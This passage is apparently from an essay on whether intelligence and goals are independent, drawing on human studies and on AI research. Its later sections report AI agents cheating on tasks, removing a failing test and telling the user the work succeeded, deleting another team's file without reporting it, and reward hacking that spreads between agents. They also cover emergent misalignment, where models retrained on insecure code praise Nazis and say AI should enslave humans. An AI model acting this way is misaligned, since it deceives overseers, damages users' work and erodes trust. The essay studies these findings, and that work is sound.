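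Consistency is a more modest standard, and it doesn't require moral facts. Parfit's man has a conflict, because on Mondays he arranges things that he hates on Tuesdays. He could resolve it by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by learning not to mind pain on Tuesdays, and consistency gives him no reason to prefer the first. Likewise, a man who is kind to his neighbours and cruel to foreigners could become consistent by being cruel to everyone.

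People also keep goals they know are arbitrary. A mother may realise that she would have loved a different baby just as much if the hospital had handed her one, but she doesn't love her own child any less for knowing this. Singer retells a story from Herodotus in which King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks how much money they would take to eat their dead fathers. They said no amount would be enough. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, how much they would take to burn them instead, and they cried out in horror. Each group could see that the other was just as certain, and neither gave up its custom.

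Singer thinks that comparisons like this weaken the hold of custom in the long run, and that they helped prepare the way for Socrates. He cites the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who found that people often go through a period of thinking that all morality is relative. The students Kohlberg studied all came out of it believing that morality has some rational basis, which is some evidence that reflection leads people in a common direction. But they were all human, and most presumably cared about other people before they began to reflect, so they may have agreed because they started with similar concerns.

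### Does the thesis leave education any power?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. Education would only help people get what they already wanted, so we should want our friends to be educated and everyone else to stay ignorant. Aaronson thinks education has also improved people's goals, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

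He doesn't deny that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips. He compares it to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science but now cares mostly about heroin. Such people exist, he says, but something usually had to separate their goals from their intelligence. He calls his own view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that the angle between intelligence and goals is large but less than 90 degrees.

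We can roughly estimate that angle for people, because if we draw two variables as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0 gives 90 degrees. Among Swedish men, the correlation of about .19 between intelligence and giving to charity gives 79 degrees. The correlation of -.01 between intelligence and agreeableness gives 91. Giving and agreeableness are only indirect signs of what people want, but on this evidence the angle is close to 90 degrees.

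Aaronson also cites the Second World War as a test of the thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the able and thoughtful people. But that side included Stalin's Soviet Union, and many of the scientists who left Germany had no choice.

Aaronson's worry about education doesn't follow from either reading of the thesis. On the possibility reading, the thesis would be true even if education improved nearly everyone's goals, as long as a highly intelligent mind with bad goals could exist. Aaronson seems to have the tendency reading in mind. In a reply to a reader of his 2025 post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described the thesis in human terms as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make anyone less likely to become a Nazi.

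Even the tendency reading is about intelligence rather than education. Schools teach facts, set examples and bring children into contact with people unlike themselves, and any of these could change what pupils care about without making them more intelligent. The 50-minute discussion of factory farming, for example, is very unlikely to have raised anyone's IQ. If schooling made every pupil kinder by the same amount, intelligence and kindness could still be uncorrelated.

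A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* was surprised to learn that academics thought college made students more ethical, and called it a hypothesis worth testing. The few tests described so far had mixed results. The ethics class changed students' behavior, but the Swedish school reform apparently didn't.

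## What carries over from humans to AI systems

Some people think criminologists have already tested the orthogonality thesis and found evidence against it. They argue that because more intelligent people commit fewer recorded crimes, more intelligent machines should be safer too.

The argument deserves an answer because humans are the only highly intelligent minds studied for long, and the link between intelligence and crime appears in whole national populations. The possibility reading of the thesis allows for such a link. But anyone who expects intelligence to make no difference to how machines behave should be able to explain why it seems to make some difference in people.

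One reply compares intelligence to the size of a rocket. Very large rockets, like the Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon, blow up less often than the small ones that new companies build. The large ones are safer because an explosion costs more, so their builders test them more. There is no reason to expect a rocket a hundred times larger than the Saturn V to be safer still if engineers built it in a hurry.

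The analogy is incomplete, because nobody tests clever children more thoroughly than other children before they go out into the world. If something besides intelligence explains why intelligent people commit fewer crimes, defenders of the orthogonality thesis have to say what it is and why a machine might lack it.

Research on crime explains much of the link between higher intelligence and fewer convictions. Intelligent people tend to have more to lose from a conviction, better self-control and easier childhoods, and they may be harder to catch. None of these has to come with intelligence in a machine.

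What we expect of machines also depends on which human correlation we extend to them. Intelligence has almost no relation to how agreeable people say they are or to misconduct at work. If we extended those findings to machines, we would expect more intelligent ones to be no kinder or more honest. More intelligent people do tend to commit less crime, but the Finnish conscripts with the highest scores did not clearly offend less than those just below them, so the trend may not continue even to the top of the human range.

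### What people share and machines may lack

Nearly everyone who has taken an intelligence test also has social emotions, which evolved because our ancestors lived in groups. Most people feel guilty when they hurt a friend and upset when they see a child in pain. Intelligence can improve their conduct by helping them see consequences they already care about.

Parents and teachers also have years to correct a child while the child is too small and too poor to do much damage. AI companies correct their models during training, but they can correct only the faults they notice, and millions of people can start using a new model on the day it is released.

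Even the most capable adults depend on others. A brilliant surgeon needs other people to grow her food, repair her car and give the anaesthetic, so she has reason to stay on good terms with at least some people. An AI system that could copy itself and do all of this work would have less reason to do so.

Finally, people fear punishment. A company can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but this deters the model only if it has goals that retraining would frustrate and expects the company to find out.

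Developers can try to build substitutes for all four, and machines with good substitutes may behave better than people do. But the substitutes, rather than intelligence, would then be making the machines safe, as testing does for large rockets.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people expect intelligent machines to be good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 people, most or all of them British, and registered their plans in advance. In a typical study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI and rated that agent's character. In some versions, the agent started with very low intelligence and became far more intelligent after a breakthrough (a pill for Tom, an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI).

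Participants who rate a cleverer machine as more moral may mean only that it would understand moral rules better, which is plausible. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing people's norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The table shows how much 362 participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed after the breakthrough.

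| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Dangerousness | +0.5 | -0.4 |

Participants expected intelligence to improve the machine's motives about twice as much as the man's. Myers and Everett point out that the reverse would make more sense, because humans depend on cooperation and would be unwise to ignore morality.

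A machine of very low intelligence may not seem to have motives, so some of the increase could come from participants starting to think of OmegaAI as something that can care. This explanation fits two of the pilot studies less well, because they began with an AI comparable to current models and participants still rated it as more moral after it became more intelligent.

The results for danger varied. In the last study, 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change the agent. They expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They may have thought it would mean well but could do more damage if something went wrong.

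According to Myers and Everett, today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but mostly because developers work hard to train them that way. People who attribute this to intelligence may therefore be roughly right about how current models behave, but for the wrong reason. They may also see less need to fund the safety work that produces this agreement.

### Do AI models know themselves?

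A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before the company trained it to act as an assistant, and much less so afterwards. Its average score across a range of exams hardly changed, so the training made the model worse at estimating whether its answers were correct without making it noticeably less able.

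In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect their own internal states. He inserted a pattern of activity representing a particular concept into a model's internal processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time. The most capable models in the study did best, so ability may help, but the models also differed in how they were trained.

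Models can fail to report even what they have just done, which should be easier. Britain's AI Security Institute set models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. Every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report this when asked. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

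A false denial doesn't necessarily show a lack of self-knowledge. The model may have misjudged what the rules allowed, or it may have the correct information and still give a false answer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) that had to update some software tests. Its written reasoning mentioned that it had removed a failing test, but in its summary it told the user that it had converted the tests successfully and left out the removal. Zhang found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

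### Reasoning models in economic games

Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and planning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four such models with versions from the same companies that answer more directly. Each model played several games, with 100 single rounds of each.

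| Model | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
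| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave away less money in every pair. It also cooperated less, although the difference was small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

Defecting earns a selfish player the most in a single round, so these results don't show that the reasoning models were short-sighted. Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

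This looks like the opposite of what Proto and colleagues found in students, where the more intelligent groups cooperated more and earned more. But the students knew how likely another round was. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had less reason to expect cooperation to pay off.

When prompted to reason step by step before choosing, GPT-4o cooperated less in the public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96% without reasoning steps to 33% with 15. A difference in training can't explain the fall, because the model was the same. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". People would probably also give less if they ended every decision by checking their own profit.

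These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since come out. Even then, a model's developer could affect cooperation more than reasoning did. Claude cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas after extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3% without it.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

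OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from the same report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
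| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about equal in general capability, but Claude cheated about five times as often. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single scenario could account for the difference. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is much harder to dismiss, because it equals cheating every time in nearly 16 scenarios.

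The comparison shows that very capable models can behave very differently from one another. It can't show whether greater capability makes models cheat less, because developers also differ in what they reward during training and how hard they try to stop cheating. If the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety work, their models will cheat less even if capability has no effect. To measure the effect of capability, researchers would need models that differ in ability but had the same safety training.

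Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, respectively. Each rate could vary by about 3 percentage points either way by chance, so there is no clear trend across versions. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) explains that AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model and not only on its capability.

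A capable model may also cheat less because it rarely needs to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. The results suggest that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. Simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use reduced cheating by about 88%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

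Other agents can change a model's conduct too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing a teammate cheat changed the agents' conduct without making them less intelligent. Schwitzgebel's explanation for the conduct of ethics professors, that people try to be about as good as those around them, would fit these agents well.

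### Emergent misalignment

When researchers compare different models, they can never be entirely sure what else differs between them. They can avoid much of this doubt by training one model a little further and seeing what changes.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, while the retrained model gave them 20% of the time. The retrained model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this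 emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what people want from the system.

Training on insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's software is a different sort of person from one who writes the same code for a class.

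Training on a few thousand programming examples probably changed the model's abilities very little. Betley and colleagues counted only coherent answers, so the misaligned model could still hold a sensible conversation.

Other experiments found the same effect with different training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on lists of numbers from a misaligned model could make it misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

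However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the extra training partly predicted where it would appear.

This suggests that the training brings out something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity, present before the extra training, that seems to correspond to a kind of character. When they blocked the pattern during training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no bad training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%.

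### What this means for the two readings

The emergent misalignment experiments support the possibility reading more directly than most human evidence can. Betley and colleagues came close to changing only a model's values, and its conduct became much worse while its intelligence stayed about the same. Nobody can do the same with a person, such as by changing only an honest accountant's values and checking whether he can still do the accounts.

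A system can behave badly without having a bad final goal. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that praises Nazis in some answers and gives ordinary help in others doesn't seem to pursue any goal very consistently. The experiments also don't show that a highly intelligent system could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

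The result most relevant to the tendency reading is that the effect was generally stronger in more capable models. Training on insecure code hardly misaligned weaker models such as GPT-3.5, but GPT-4.1, which is more capable than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about half the time. Another study, which Betley and colleagues cite, also found more misalignment in larger models, except in the Gemma family. More capable models seem to draw broader conclusions from what they learn, including bad lessons. If this is also true of good lessons, capability and good conduct could be positively correlated among carefully trained models and negatively correlated among badly trained ones. The tendency reading would then be wrong for both groups, and the correlation across all AI systems would depend on how many of each kind people build.

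These models also learned from human writing, so they aren't random samples from the space of possible minds. In stories and news reports, a person who sabotages software is also more likely than most to lie or give cruel advice. A model that has learned these associations may take on several of that character's traits when its training rewards one. Psychological research on which human traits go together may therefore be a useful guide to current models, even though machines have no equivalent of a human brain or childhood.

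Evidence from human minds is less useful for predicting how intelligence will affect the conduct of AI systems. Human writing describes both kind nurses and patient con artists, and a more capable model can imitate either one better. An AI system that learned mainly by trial and error, with little human text, might resemble neither.
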